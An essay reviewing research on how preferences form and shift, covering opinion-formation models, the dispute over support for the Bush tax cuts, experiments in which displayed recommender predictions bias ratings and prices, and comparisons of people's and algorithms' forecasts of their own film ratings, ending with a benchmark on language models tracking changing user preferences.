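Their account complicates the distinction between new information and a preference shift. Ines wanted short journeys and low bills throughout, and only her beliefs about the charge changed. Yet she now favours a policy she used to oppose, and may favour it for years. Information can therefore cause a lasting shift in what people favour without changing their underlying aims. The example also suggests that a recommender trained on choices would miss much of how such a shift develops. After the friend's report, Ines would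 still have voted against the charge, so her voting record would not have shown that she was close to changing her mind.

### Recalled reasons and running tallies

Political scientists disagree about what people keep in memory between the times they give an opinion. In memory-based models, people store reasons and work out an opinion when they need one. John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) calls these reasons considerations. Most people have considerations on both sides of an issue, and when an interviewer asks for their opinion, they average the ones that come to mind.

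Stanley Kelley and Thad Mirer had proposed a simpler rule in *The Simple Act of Voting* (1974). They took what people told interviewers they liked and disliked about the parties and candidates, counted each item equally, and predicted a vote for the side with the better balance. They broke ties by predicting a vote for the person's usual party. The rule predicted 88% of votes correctly.

Milton Lodge and his colleagues proposed an "on-line" model, meaning that people judge information as it arrives. A voter who learns a fact about a candidate adjusts an overall impression, called a running tally, and may then forget the fact. When asked for her opinion, she reports the tally.

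Suppose Ines learns six things about Holt, a candidate for mayor, during a campaign that takes place while she still opposes the congestion charge.

| What Ines learns about Holt | Her reaction | Running tally |
|---|---|---|
| Cut bus fares | +2 | 2 |
| Wants a congestion charge | −2 | 0 |
| Admitted a budget mistake | +1 | 1 |
| Reopened a library | +2 | 3 |
| Missed several council votes | −1 | 2 |
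| Took a free trip from a donor | −1 | 1 |

If she keeps a running tally, she finishes the campaign mildly in favour of Holt and will say so whatever the interviewer has just asked about. If she works from memory, her answer depends on the preceding conversation. After questions about public services, she might recall the fares, the library and the free trip, which average +1. After questions about traffic, she might recall the congestion charge, the fares and the missed votes, which average about −0.3. She would then give opposite answers in the same week, although she had learned nothing new and was sincere both times.

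The on-line model can also explain Kelley and Mirer's success. When an interviewer asks Ines what she likes about Holt, she looks for reasons and most easily finds ones that fit the impression she already has. She mentions the library, although she has liked Holt since the cut in bus fares. Her stated reasons would then be rationalisations rather than causes of her vote, but they would still predict it because both came from the tally. A high rate of correct predictions therefore does not show which of the two models is right.

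Experiments that follow people over time distinguish the models better. In *The Responsive Voter* (1995), Lodge, Marco Steenbergen and Shawn Brau gave participants campaign material about fictional candidates and questioned the participants again after delays. They soon forgot most of the material, but their opinions of the candidates still reflected it. So someone who can't name any of a candidate's policies may still have responded sensibly to them.

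People probably use both methods. Reid Hastie and Bernadette Park found in 1986 that people form a judgement as they go when they expect to need one, and rely on memory when a request surprises them. Voters know they will have to choose between candidates, so they plausibly keep a running tally for each one. Few expect a survey call about tax law, so they probably answer those questions from memory.

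The models imply different ways to predict future answers from past ones. If Ines keeps a tally, her latest answer sums up everything before it and is a good forecast of the next, while her stated reasons add little. If she works from memory, any single answer is a noisy sample from a mixed store of reasons, so a forecaster should average many answers and record what came just before each. The on-line model suits a film site better than a survey about unfamiliar issues, though applying it to recommenders is again an inference. Members of the site know that they will rate what they watch, and the fitting procedure resembles a running tally because it adjusts a taste vector a little after each rating.

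### Who changes, and in response to whom

Zaller's model also predicts which people will change their minds. A message has to get past two obstacles, because a person must first take it in and then accept it. Politically aware people, meaning those who follow and understand politics, take in more messages. But they are also better at noticing when a message conflicts with their values or comes from the other side, so they reject more of the messages they take in. The chance of a change is the product of the two probabilities. These invented figures are for a message of ordinary prominence that runs against a person's leanings:

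| Political awareness | Chance of taking it in | Chance of accepting it once taken in | Chance of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Middling | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| High | 90% | 10% | 9% |

People with moderate political awareness change their views most because they hear enough to be influenced but know too little to resist. This pattern depends on how prominent the message is. If a presidential campaign repeats a message until 70% of the least aware people take it in, their chance of changing their views rises to 56%, higher than everyone else's. A feed that shows political messages to people who would never have looked for them might have a similar effect, though this too is an inference. It would most raise the chance of taking in a message for the people who are most likely to accept it once they do.

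The wording of a message matters because it can bring some considerations to mind ahead of others. In a 1997 experiment by Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley, people were more willing to tolerate a Ku Klux Klan rally if the news report they saw treated it as a matter of free speech rather than public order.

The source of a message also matters. Lupia and Mathew McCubbins argue in *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998) that a speaker persuades only listeners who believe that the speaker knows something useful and has a reason to be truthful. Shared interests or a penalty for lying can supply that reason. Even an expert will not persuade Ines if she distrusts them. Druckman found in *On the Limits of Framing Effects* (2001) that the same wording influenced people when he attributed it to a credible source but not when he attributed it to one they did not respect.

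### Stable preferences and competing messages

Druckman and Lupia's 2000 review cautions against treating preference reversals as evidence that people have no real preferences, as some scholars had, because some preferences are stable outside the laboratory. Most people keep the same party and religion for many years, through many conversations and changes in how the choices are worded. A voter's choice between two familiar parties is also seldom as close as a choice between two matched bets.

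Preferences this stable could still come from interaction with the environment. Someone whose family, friends and news sources all favour one party keeps receiving reasons to favour it. Her preference may look inherent because her surroundings stay the same. A recommender that learns her politics from her clicks and then shows her more of the same could become part of those surroundings, but neither review has evidence that tests this.

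The 2016 review then discusses settings in which several persuaders compete. They must first compete for attention, because people notice only a small part of what reaches them and an unnoticed message can't change their beliefs. Early experiments on wording often removed this obstacle by showing each participant a single message, which also removed opposing arguments. When Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004) gave people both sides' versions of an issue, participants tended to choose the position that fitted their existing principles.

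Values also affect how people use the information they notice. Two voters can believe the same budget forecast and draw opposite conclusions from it if one puts public services first and the other puts low taxes first. Identities, such as belonging to a party or a church, influence whom people trust and can make a claim harder to accept when accepting it would set them against their own group.

Both models of opinion help explain the effects of timing. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Dennis Chong and Druckman gave people opposing messages at different times. Most participants gave more weight to the latest message because the effect of the earlier one had faded. Those who formed a deliberate opinion when they read the first message kept that opinion, as the on-line model predicts. A feed determines the order in which people see messages, so order might matter as much as content, at least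 for readers who are not trying to form an opinion.

### The dispute over the Bush tax cuts

Researchers' forecasts of what people would prefer if they were better informed can depend heavily on one assumption, as a dispute about American tax policy shows.

In 2001 President George W. Bush signed a tax cut worth more than $1.3 trillion over ten years. By one estimate, 36% of the benefits went to the richest 1% of households and 20% to the bottom 60%. In *Homer Gets a Tax Cut*, Bartels (2003) asked why so many ordinary Americans supported it. He used the 2002 National Election Study, a telephone survey of 1,511 people. Among those with an opinion, supporters outnumbered opponents by more than two to one, although more than half of the public thought the rich paid too little tax.

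Much of this support seemed to involve little thought. Bartels reports that more than 40% of respondents said they had not thought about the tax cut. Those who had an opinion seemed to base it on their own tax bills. People who thought their own taxes were too high were much more likely to favour the cut, and Bartels attributes 58% of its net support to this feeling. Opinions about rich people's taxes made no difference once he controlled for party, ideology and views on government spending.

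He then estimated what better information would do. The interviewers had rated each person's knowledge of politics on a five-point scale. Bartels compared people with different ratings while holding party and income constant. In simplified form, his equation was:

support = a + b × information + c × party

Support runs from −1 (strongly opposed) to +1 (strongly in favour), and information from 0 to 1. The equation gave average support of 0.84 among the least informed and −0.06 among the best informed. Bartels concluded that the public's strong support appeared to come from ignorance. He said this conclusion depends on the assumption that the difference between people who know more and people who know less shows how acquiring information would change someone's view. The published version, *Homer Gets a Tax Cut* (2005), went further and attributed the support "entirely" to simple ignorance.

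The same method gave a different result for the estate tax, which only the wealthiest 1 or 2% of taxpayers pay. Almost 70% of respondents wanted to abolish it, and the well-informed were as likely to want this as anyone else, so the method did not automatically show informed people opposing tax cuts. Bartels also looked at low- and middle-income people who wanted more public spending, disliked growing inequality, partly blamed government policy for it and thought the rich paid too little tax. Of this group, 66% still favoured abolition.

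Lupia, one of the two authors of the reviews, answered Bartels with three colleagues. Lupia, Levine and colleagues (2006), in *Were Bush Tax Cut Supporters "Simply Ignorant?"*, objected to the single b in the equation. The party term lets Republicans start from a higher level of support than Democrats, but b makes information move both groups by the same amount in the same direction. They went back to the survey and looked at the groups separately. These are the shares who supported the tax cut, among people with an opinion:

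| Group | Average or lower information | Fairly high | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 54% | 39% | 35% |
| Republicans | 89% | 91% | 96% |
| Liberals | 51% | 41% | 37% |
| Conservatives | 82% | 85% | 88% |

Support was lower among better-informed Democrats and liberals, and slightly higher among better-informed Republicans and conservatives. Lupia and colleagues estimated b at −1.57 for Democrats and +0.10 for Republicans, and the Republican figure was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gap between the two estimates is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The exact sizes are less reliable, because the estimate for liberals was −2.23, a larger fall than the scale from +1 to −1 allows.

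Zaller's model would predict this pattern. Republican and Democratic politicians disagreed about the tax cut, and people who follow politics closely know which arguments come from their own side. The gap between Republican and Democratic voters should therefore widen as political awareness rises.

In *Homer Gets a Warm Hug*, Bartels (2007) accepted that well-informed Republicans and conservatives strongly supported the tax cut, but denied that this refuted his claim, which was about the public as a whole. He argued that his critics' own analysis implied that a fully informed public would have been lukewarm at best. If information turns Democrats against a policy and doesn't change Republicans' views, average support falls.

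How much support falls depends on which of his critics' numbers one uses. Suppose every Democrat and Republican in the survey who had an opinion answered like the best-informed members of their party. The percentages in the table imply that support would drop only from about 69% to 67%. The separate equations for the two parties imply a larger drop, from the actual average of 0.35 to between 0.1 and 0.2 on a scale from −1 to +1. This drop is larger partly because the equations correct for error in the interviewers' ratings. Two ratings of the same person, usually by different interviewers, had a correlation of only 0.35. The correction is reasonable in principle, but with ratings this noisy it makes the forecast imprecise.

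Lupia and colleagues therefore make the stronger case about individuals, while Bartels's claim about the average is defensible but uncertain. The phrase "entirely attributable to simple ignorance" is too strong on either reading, because the best-informed Republicans were almost unanimous in their support.

### What nobody observed

Both analyses compare different people rather than the same people before and after they learn more. Lupia and colleagues point out that researchers can seldom observe what someone would have thought with more information. Well-informed people may also differ from others in education, interest in politics and choice of news, and any of these might explain their opinions. The comparison of support also leaves out the large group who had not thought about the tax cut, so anyone forecasting the informed opinions of the whole public has to guess what this group would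 think.

Calling people "informed" also requires specifying what they are informed about. Lupia and colleagues imagine people learning that the tax cut would bring long-term growth but increase inequality in the short run. A liberal and a conservative could both believe this and still disagree about whether the tradeoff was worthwhile. Experts did not all oppose the policy, either. The economist Alan Blinder, who had served under President Clinton, thought the first year's cut was too small.

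Even opinions that seem to contradict each other are hard to interpret. Someone who calls inequality bad and supports the tax cut may have failed to connect the two. Or she may care about inequality but care more about an immediate boost to the economy, or she may have exaggerated her dislike of inequality to sound better to the interviewer. Her survey answers would be the same in all three cases, but more information would be likely to change her mind only in the first.

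The people who had not thought about the tax cut may have been paying attention to something else. Respondents could also say that they had not thought about, or had no interest in, a possible war in Iraq, corporate scandals and the 2002 election campaign. Of the 1,187 people who answered all four questions, only 18 had thought about none of the four subjects. This is the competition for attention that the 2016 review describes, and it means that not having thought about one policy is poor evidence of ignorance about politics in general.

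A recommender designed to predict what Ines would want if she knew more would face the same problems. This is an inference, since the dispute was not about recommenders, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose an article about the congestion charge raises support by 20 percentage points among cyclists and lowers it by 10 among drivers. In a city with equal numbers of each, the average effect is a gain of 5 points. A model that used one effect for everyone would predict that gain for Ines, who drives, and get the direction wrong. Separate estimates for cyclists and drivers would fix this case, but only because someone already knew that this division mattered.

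Past behaviour alone is unlikely to reveal how information changes people's preferences, since people choose much of what they read. Researchers can learn more from persuasion trials, which give information to randomly selected people and compare them with others who did not receive it. *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion* (Druckman, 2022) sets out a way to organise such research. These trials compare groups, however, so a forecast for an individual user still assumes that the user would respond like the people they are grouped with.

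## Experiments in which a displayed prediction changes the rating

The predicted rating that a site shows beside an item is a much smaller influence than a political argument, but randomised experiments have measured its effect too. Since at least 2011, Adomavicius and colleagues have studied how it influences people's own ratings, an effect they call preference pollution.

### Rating the same film twice

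In an earlier test, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (*Is Seeing Believing?*, 2003) asked MovieLens users to rate films they had already rated. When the screen showed no prediction, people gave much the same ratings as before. In other cases, the screen showed a "predicted" rating that was actually the person's earlier rating raised or lowered by one point.

People tended to shift their ratings towards the displayed prediction, whether or not it was accurate. Changing the rating scale made much less difference. Users could also detect systems that manipulated predictions, so a site that inflated predictions to sell more films might lose their trust.

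These users were remembering films they had seen some time before, and a displayed prediction may influence people more when their memory has faded. Later experimenters therefore asked people for ratings immediately after they had watched or read something new.

### Television programmes and jokes

Adomavicius, Bockstedt, Curley and Zhang ran three such experiments and described them in a 2011 workshop paper, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, and a 2013 journal article, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* The figures below come from the workshop paper.

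In the first experiment, 206 people watched an episode of a little-known sitcom that was new to them, then rated it from 1 to 5 stars. Most saw an invented prediction of either 1.5 or 4.5 stars, some before the episode and some after it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from a normal recommender, and others that it was a tentative guess by a system in early development.

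| When the prediction appeared | Description of the system | Average rating after seeing 1.5 | Average rating after seeing 4.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | Normal | 2.78 | 3.48 | 0.70 |
| After the episode | Normal | 2.88 | 3.43 | 0.55 |
| Before the episode | In early development | 2.83 | 3.08 | 0.25 |

People who saw no prediction rated the episode 3.22 on average. The predictions were unrelated to anyone's taste, but they moved the average rating by more than half a star when the system sounded normal.

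The second experiment used a real recommender trained on ratings from the first. Each of 197 new participants watched a programme that was new to them, with a predicted rating between 2.5 and 3.5 stars. Each participant saw the true prediction, the prediction raised by 1.5 stars, the prediction lowered by 1.5 stars, or no prediction. Ratings were 0.40 stars above the true prediction in the raised group and 0.12 below it in the lowered group, a statistically significant difference. People who saw the true prediction rated almost exactly as highly on average as people who saw none.

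In the third experiment, 61 people rated 50 jokes so that the recommender could learn their tastes, then rated 40 more with predictions beside them. The researchers had altered 30 of those predictions, by amounts from −1.5 to +1.5 stars.

| Change to the displayed prediction | Average rating minus true prediction |
|---|---|
| −1.5 | −0.53 |
| −1.0 | −0.41 |
| −0.5 | −0.23 |
| None | −0.20 |
| +0.5 | 0.07 |
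| +1.0 | 0.28 |
| +1.5 | 0.53 |

On average, each star added to the prediction raised the rating by about 0.35 stars, and each star removed lowered it by a similar amount. The correlation between the alteration and a person's ratings averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87, so some participants' ratings shifted greatly and others' apparently did not shift at all.

The 0.35 that the 2022 review by Adomavicius and colleagues gives as the general size of the effect is the slope for jokes. The review reports a pull in the same direction for films, television programmes and songs, but the effect in the television experiments was smaller. The high and low predictions there were three stars apart, and ratings differed by 0.52 to 0.70 stars when the system sounded normal, which is 0.17 to 0.23 stars for each star of difference in the prediction. A twenty-minute episode may give people more to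 base a rating on than a joke does, in which case the lower figures are the better guide to films.

### Songs that people paid for

Participants who rate items in a laboratory spend no money, so they might go along with a displayed number because they have no reason to resist it. In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018), the same four researchers asked people to name prices, from 0 to 99 cents, for digital songs they did not own. Each song had a star rating beside it, which was random in the first experiment and an altered version of a real prediction in the second. In the third, participants also had to listen to a sample of each song before naming a price.

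An extra star raised the price by almost 20% according to the 2022 review, but by 10–15% according to the Carlson School of Management, where two of the researchers work. The paper's online appendix shows that the effect differed between the experiments, which helps explain the discrepancy. The percentages here are converted from its logarithmic models.

| Experiment | Rise in price per displayed star | The same effect in cents | Rise per star of the recommender's true prediction |
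|---|---|---|---|
| Random ratings | about 18% | 3.6 | 6.3 cents |
| Altered predictions | about 13% | 2.2 | 8.8 cents |
| Altered predictions, after listening | about 10% | 2.0 | 8.5 cents |

"Almost 20%" therefore applies only to the experiment with random ratings, and about 10% is a better estimate for people who have just heard the song. The last column uses the true prediction as a rough measure of taste. In the third experiment, a one-star difference in the true prediction changed what people would pay about four times as much as a one-star difference in the displayed rating, so the price depended mainly on taste but also on the display.

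### How the pull flatters accuracy scores

Suppose Ines would give a musical 3 stars if she had seen no prediction, but the site shows her a prediction of 4. With a pull of 0.35, she reports

3 + 0.35 × (4 − 3) = 3.35

The site compares its prediction with her report and records an error of 4 − 3.35 = 0.65, but the true error is 1. More generally, if k is the strength of the pull, the measured error is (1 − k) times the true error, so the pull always makes the prediction look more accurate than it is.

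Many accuracy scores square each error before averaging, which further overstates the system's accuracy. Here the squared error falls from 1 to about 0.42. The displayed prediction's pull on the rating also slows learning, because the fitting procedure adjusts Ines's taste vector in proportion to the measured error. The procedure makes only 65% of the correction it should, and the remaining error may persist through repeated retraining.

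The distortion can also make a worse recommender look better than its replacement. Suppose the site tests a new system on old data, and the new system predicts 2.4 stars for the musical. Its true error is 0.6 stars, compared with 1 star for the current system. But Ines reported 3.35, so the measured error is 0.95 for the new system and 0.65 for the current one. The site would keep the worse system because users saw that system's predictions when they gave their ratings.

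This example assumes that the pull closes the same share of every gap between taste and prediction. If it did, errors should vary about 35% less when people see a true prediction than when they see none. In the joke experiment, the standard deviation of the errors, a measure of their spread, was 0.97 stars with a true prediction on the screen and 1.07 without one, or 9% less. In the second television experiment, it was 0.96 with a prediction and 0.94 without, so there was no reduction. These comparisons are rough, because the jokes without predictions always came last and the television groups had only about 50 people each. Still, they suggest that displaying predictions raises accuracy scores by less than the example implies. One possible reason is that much of the error is noise in how people convert an experience into a star rating, which a displayed number may do little to remove.

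Even a small distortion can matter when designers compare prediction methods. The song researchers tested six methods before choosing one. The best had a typical error of 0.779 stars, about 5% lower than the 0.819 of a simple method that used only user and song averages. A 9% reduction in error caused only by displaying the predictions would be larger than that difference.

The problem affects the public MovieLens datasets, which many researchers use. Harper and Konstan (2015) warn that the site's predictions influenced the ratings in these datasets. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also lists the displayed prediction as a possible source of bias in MovieLens ratings. It adds that the site records when members enter a rating but not when they watched the film, which makes the effects of its recommendations harder to detect. One way to avoid the problem is to use ratings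 that came before the prediction. *You Know What You Will Like* does this with films that members had rated and later reported not having seen, because a member's new guess could not have influenced the old rating.

### Why ratings move

According to the oldest explanation for anchoring, a person who is unsure how much she liked a film starts from the displayed number and stops adjusting at the first rating that seems plausible. This fits the 2003 experiment, in which people rated films from memory. As Adomavicius and colleagues point out, it fits less well with later experiments, in which people had just watched an episode or heard a song. But those experiments probably reduced uncertainty about the rating scale much less than uncertainty about the item, because someone can know exactly how an episode felt and still not know whether to give it 3 stars or 3.5.

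Another possible explanation is priming, in which a high prediction puts people in a favourable mood, so that they notice the good jokes and enjoy the episode more. If so, the prediction should have a larger effect when shown before the episode than after it. The first television experiment found no significant difference, although the gap between ratings with high and low predictions was slightly larger when the prediction came first. A prediction shown after the episode cannot have changed the experience of watching it, so the effect seems to arise largely when people choose their rating. This suggests an expression effect rather than a preference shift.

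People may also treat the prediction as evidence. A recommender with data from thousands of ratings could give Ines information about how people with her taste usually use the scale. If so, a less trustworthy system should have less influence, and the 2013 article concludes that perceived reliability does matter. The evidence in the workshop paper is suggestive at best. The gap was 0.70 stars with the normal system and 0.25 stars with the system in early development, and the smaller gap was not statistically significant. But the difference between the two gaps is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so chance could easily have produced it.

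Finally, a prediction may have more influence when it uses the same scale as the answer. Someone who sees "4.5 stars" and must then enter a number of stars can start from 4.5. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019) supports this explanation with randomised experiments in which predictions influenced ratings more when the two had the same format. But matching scales cannot be the whole cause, because star ratings also changed the prices, in cents, that people put on songs.

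No single explanation covers all these results. Raters' uncertainty about how to use the scale, together with some trust in the system, would explain most of them, but none of the experiments tested that combination directly.

### Lists without predicted ratings

Many sites show a top-N list instead of predicted ratings. This is a short list of the items the recommender ranks highest, such as ten films labelled "Picks for you". In three laboratory experiments, *Effects of Personalized and Aggregate Top-N Recommendation Lists on User Preference Ratings* (2021) found no detectable bias from such lists, whether the items suited the individual user or simply had the highest average ratings. When the researchers added numerical ratings to the lists, the bias returned.

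The effect on ratings seems to come mainly or entirely from the displayed number. Merely telling people that a recommender picked something for them does not measurably raise their rating of it. So if the site lists the courtroom drama first for Ines without showing 4.36 beside it, these experiments give no reason to think that her 4.5 stars are inflated. The same applies to a social media feed that ranks posts by predictions its readers never see.

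The test of lists used a weaker contrast than the test of ratings, which compared predictions of 1.5 and 4.5 stars. The researchers could not sensibly offer people a list of the films they would like least, so they compared lists labelled as top picks with unlabelled lists. In the first television experiment, the high prediction alone did not raise ratings significantly above those of people who saw no prediction. The test of lists could therefore have missed a small effect. But the bias returned when ratings appeared, so lists without numbers are unlikely to have an effect of similar size.

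Recommendation lists also influence which items people rate, so the resulting data are unrepresentative. Adomavicius and colleagues treat this as a separate problem. Removing the predicted rating does not solve it.

It also leaves any average rating from other customers on the screen. In experiments with jokes, average ratings and personalised predictions pulled people's own ratings by similar amounts (an earlier conference version is *Understanding effects of personalized vs. aggregate ratings on user preferences*). When both were shown, the pull was no stronger, and the personalised prediction appeared to have more influence than the average. As of the 2022 review, it was not known whether written reviews and other social cues have the same effect.

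### Reducing the pull, and how long it lasts

Some site operators want to keep showing predictions because customers find them useful when choosing. The 2019 experiments compared seven ways of displaying them. Graphical displays produced less bias than equivalent numbers, but none of the seven removed it. Netflix shows predictions as a "percent match" and collects ratings as a thumbs up or down. The two formats use different scales, which might reduce the bias, but the 2022 review only suggests that researchers test them.

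Hiding the prediction on the page where people enter their ratings probably wouldn't stop it from influencing those ratings. In the first television experiment, people who saw the prediction before the episode were still influenced by it at least 20 minutes later. A site could instead hide predictions everywhere for a random sample of items and measure its true error using only the ratings of those items, though it would lose some of the benefit of its predictions on them.

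Another possibility is to correct the ratings afterwards. If the site knows that it displayed 4 and that the pull is 0.35, it can recover Ines's unpolluted rating from her report of 3.35:

(3.35 − 0.35 × 4) / 0.65 = 3

But if the pull on Ines is really 0.17, she reports 3.17, and the same formula gives about 2.7. The correction then increases the error from 0.17 to almost 0.3. Since people in the joke experiment differed so much, a single correction for everyone could make many individual ratings less accurate.

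Adomavicius and colleagues also describe a 2017 method by Zhang, Zhao and Lui for correcting the influence of other people's past ratings. It assumes that users shift their ratings towards past ratings that are close to an item's actual quality and away from those that are far from it. The method improved predictions somewhat, but as of the 2022 review, no experiment had confirmed the assumption. In the joke experiment, users' ratings did not shift away from the displayed prediction, at least for alterations of up to 1.5 stars.

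Researchers know much less about how long the effect lasts. Most experiments ended once participants gave a rating or a price, and in 2022 Adomavicius and colleagues still listed effects after a day, a week or a month as a subject for future work. They also did not know whether the bias would build up as a site collected more ratings or correct itself over time.

A follow-up could ask participants for a second rating a month later, with no prediction shown. If the gap between the high and low groups had disappeared, that would support an expression effect. If it remained, people might have come to like the programme more, or they might just be repeating the rating they remembered giving. The researchers could distinguish these explanations by letting participants choose between a new episode of the same programme and an episode of another one. People who had come to like the programme more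 should choose it more often than people who only remembered their rating.

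## How well people and machines predict what a person will like

A site that hides its predictions keeps them from influencing ratings, but the predictions can still be wrong. The site could also ask Ines how much she expects to like a film. A 2026 comparison on MovieLens suggests that her answer would add a good deal to what a recommender can work out from other people's ratings, although most earlier research suggested that it would add little.

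### The case for machine prediction

Predicting one's own future feelings is known as affective forecasting. Kahneman and Snell (1992), in *Predicting a changing taste*, distinguished three meanings of "liking". Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a choice, and Ines reveals something about it when she clicks on a film. Experienced utility is how good the outcome feels, which she tries to report when she rates the film afterwards. Predicted utility is how good a person expects the outcome to feel, which she expresses when she guesses beforehand how much she will like the film.

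People are poor at predicting how repeated exposure will change their liking for something, such as an ice cream. Paul Rozin and Karlene Hanko found the same with two new foods and two new body products. Rozin (2009), in *Time management*, reports that people were very poor at predicting how their liking would change after a week of use.

Knowing how another person reacted to an experience can help people predict their own reaction. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert, 2009) describes two experiments with students. In the first, women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some read a short description of the man, and others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. In the second, 88 students predicted how they would feel about an evaluation by a peer. In both experiments, students who knew only how someone else had reacted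 made more accurate predictions than students who had information about the event itself. Participants believed that information about the event would lead to more accurate predictions.

Surrogation means using someone else's reaction to predict one's own. Collaborative filtering does this on a large scale, with the advantage that it can select people whose past reactions resemble the user's.

In *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009), Gilbert told the Harvard Gazette that knowing how much someone else enjoyed an experience is more useful than knowing anything about the experience itself. The experiments are too narrow to support such a general claim. The speed-dating result is based on 25 predictions, and it is hard to tell from a short description how a conversation will go. Ines often knows much more about a film, such as whether she liked the director's last one.

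In *Making sense of recommendations*, Yeomans, Shah and colleagues found that recommenders also predicted which jokes a person would find funny better than strangers, friends and family did, yet people were reluctant to rely on them. According to *It’s No Joke*, a summary of this research, the team used 33 jokes and recruited 75 pairs of people, including spouses and close friends.

In an earlier comparison on MovieLens, Krishnan and colleagues (2008) found that collaborative filtering predicted members' ratings better on average than other members did. But *Recommendation as Generalization* notes that in the same study even strangers could beat the software when a user's profile was unusual. In both the joke and the film comparisons, people predicted someone else's reactions, so neither shows whether a recommender can predict Ines's reactions better than Ines can.

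### Members' forecasts of films they had not seen

Chen and colleagues directly compared people's predictions with machine predictions. From March 2023 to May 2024, MovieLens showed members film titles on its homepage and asked whether they had seen each film. Members who had not seen a film could say how many stars they expected to give it and how sure they were. They made 26,020 forecasts. For 551 of these, made by 277 members, the member rated the film at least a day later, typically after about two months. The researchers left out earlier ratings because most arrived within half an hour, too soon for anyone to have watched the film.

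They compared each forecast with the site's own prediction and with models they trained on up to 33 million ratings. These models included matrix factorisation, an item-neighbourhood model that predicted a rating from the member's ratings of similar films, and a model that combined all the machine forecasts with other information about the film and the member. In the table, a correlation of 1 means that forecasts and ratings rose and fell perfectly together, and 0 means no such relationship. The last column covers pairs of films that the same member later rated differently, for which guessing would give 50%.

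| Forecaster | Correlation with later rating | Average error, in stars | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The member | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Combined model | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Item neighbourhood | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% |
| MovieLens | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |

Members clearly did best at predicting how high the rating would be. MovieLens scored low partly because of the films in the comparison. It had ranked 445 of the 551 among its top hundred for that member, so its predictions for them were all high and close together. In a broader sample of 60 films, its correlation rose to 0.54, but the members' also rose, to 0.84. Preference pollution is unlikely to explain the members' lead, because it would have made the site's predictions look more accurate.

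Members had a smaller advantage in ordering films, 5 to 8 percentage points over the trained models, and this difference could be due to chance. Only 77 members had given different ratings to at least two films, so the study could easily have missed a modest advantage for either side. The ordering result matters because a recommender mainly needs to put films in the right order. If it predicts 4.5 stars for a film Ines will give 4, and 3.5 for one she will give 3, it overestimates both ratings but still ranks the films correctly.

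The best forecasts used both sources. Adding the member's forecast to the combined model reduced its average squared error from 0.921 to 0.685, or 26%. Adding the machine information to the member's forecast and stated certainty helped much less, and that improvement could have been due to chance. Members apparently knew things that their past ratings did not show, perhaps that a trailer had bored them or that a trusted friend had loved the film.

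This extra knowledge was most useful when the site had little data. For the third of films with the fewest ratings, the correlation for members' forecasts was 0.65, compared with 0.41 for matrix factorisation. A site would also need to ask about each film separately, because summaries of a member's forecasts for other films added no detectable accuracy, even when the researchers gave more weight to similar films. Since members ignored nearly all of the prompts, a site would probably do best to ask about a few little-known films it is already considering recommending to that member.

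These results are compatible with the finding that people misjudge how their liking will change. Someone may know that she will enjoy a film on Friday but not how she will feel about the genre after watching it every night for a week.

### Which forecasts could be checked

Only 2.1% of the forecasts led to a usable rating, and these were not a random sample. Members later rated 10.2% of the films they had forecast at five stars, but only 0.6% of those they had forecast at one. Someone who expects to hate a film will probably never watch it, so nobody will learn whether the forecast was wrong.

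Chen and colleagues scored every forecaster on the same 551 cases, but those cases could still favour one of them. They therefore estimated each forecast's chance of leading to a rating and gave more weight to forecasts with a lower chance, so one with a 1% chance counted ten times as much as one with a 10% chance. They limited this check to films that already had at least 195 ratings, because members almost never went on to rate obscure ones. In this check, the members' correlation was 0.75, compared with 0.53 for matrix factorisation, 0.54 for the item-neighbourhood model and 0.44 for MovieLens.

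The check makes it less likely that selection created the members' lead, but it corrects only for differences the researchers measured. Suppose Ines tends to rate films that turn out as she expected and leaves the others unrated. Her forecasts would look more accurate than they are, and the weights would not fix this. Assigning films to people after they make their forecasts would avoid the problem.

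Making a forecast could also influence the later rating, because someone who has said "four stars" may want to be consistent. If so, the correlation between forecasts and ratings should weaken as people forget what they said. It was still 0.69 among ratings entered at least 30 days after the forecast, and after six months it was 0.59, compared with 0.37 for matrix factorisation.

That influence was impossible for the 238 films that members had rated, typically about four years earlier, but now said they had not seen. Members' forecasts for these films had a correlation of 0.67 with their old ratings, which is good evidence that the forecasts contain information about taste. Still, members may have dimly remembered some of the films, which would make them easier to forecast than films they had never seen. The machines did at least as well, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.73. They had plenty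 of data, because most of these films were well known and the members had rated many others.

### Forecasting preferences that change

A system that accurately predicts which film someone will watch this spring may still fail to follow her taste over several years. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models notice when a user's preferences change. It contains six months of generated conversations between an assistant and each of 360 simulated users. In one example, a user who likes to discuss philosophy through questions becomes a chief executive and from then on prefers direct advice. She mentions the new job but does not say that her preference has changed. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the model must choose the reply that suits her now from five options. One of the wrong options matches her old preference.

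The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the 4,245 questions correctly, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Scores below 20% are possible because the researchers kept only questions that five test models had all answered incorrectly without the conversation history. When models chose wrongly, they picked the outdated preference 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong options.

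Models averaged 25.1% when a preference had changed and 27.9% when it had not. Failure to update therefore explains only a small part of the low scores, as the models struggled to work out even stable preferences from long histories.

The researchers examined the update problem more closely by testing two newer models on 200 questions about changed preferences. With the full history, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5%. Neither improved when the researchers removed the irrelevant conversations, but their scores then rose by 22 and 11 percentage points, respectively, when the researchers added one sentence stating the new preference. The main difficulty therefore seems to be inferring what an event means for a preference, rather than finding the event in a long record.

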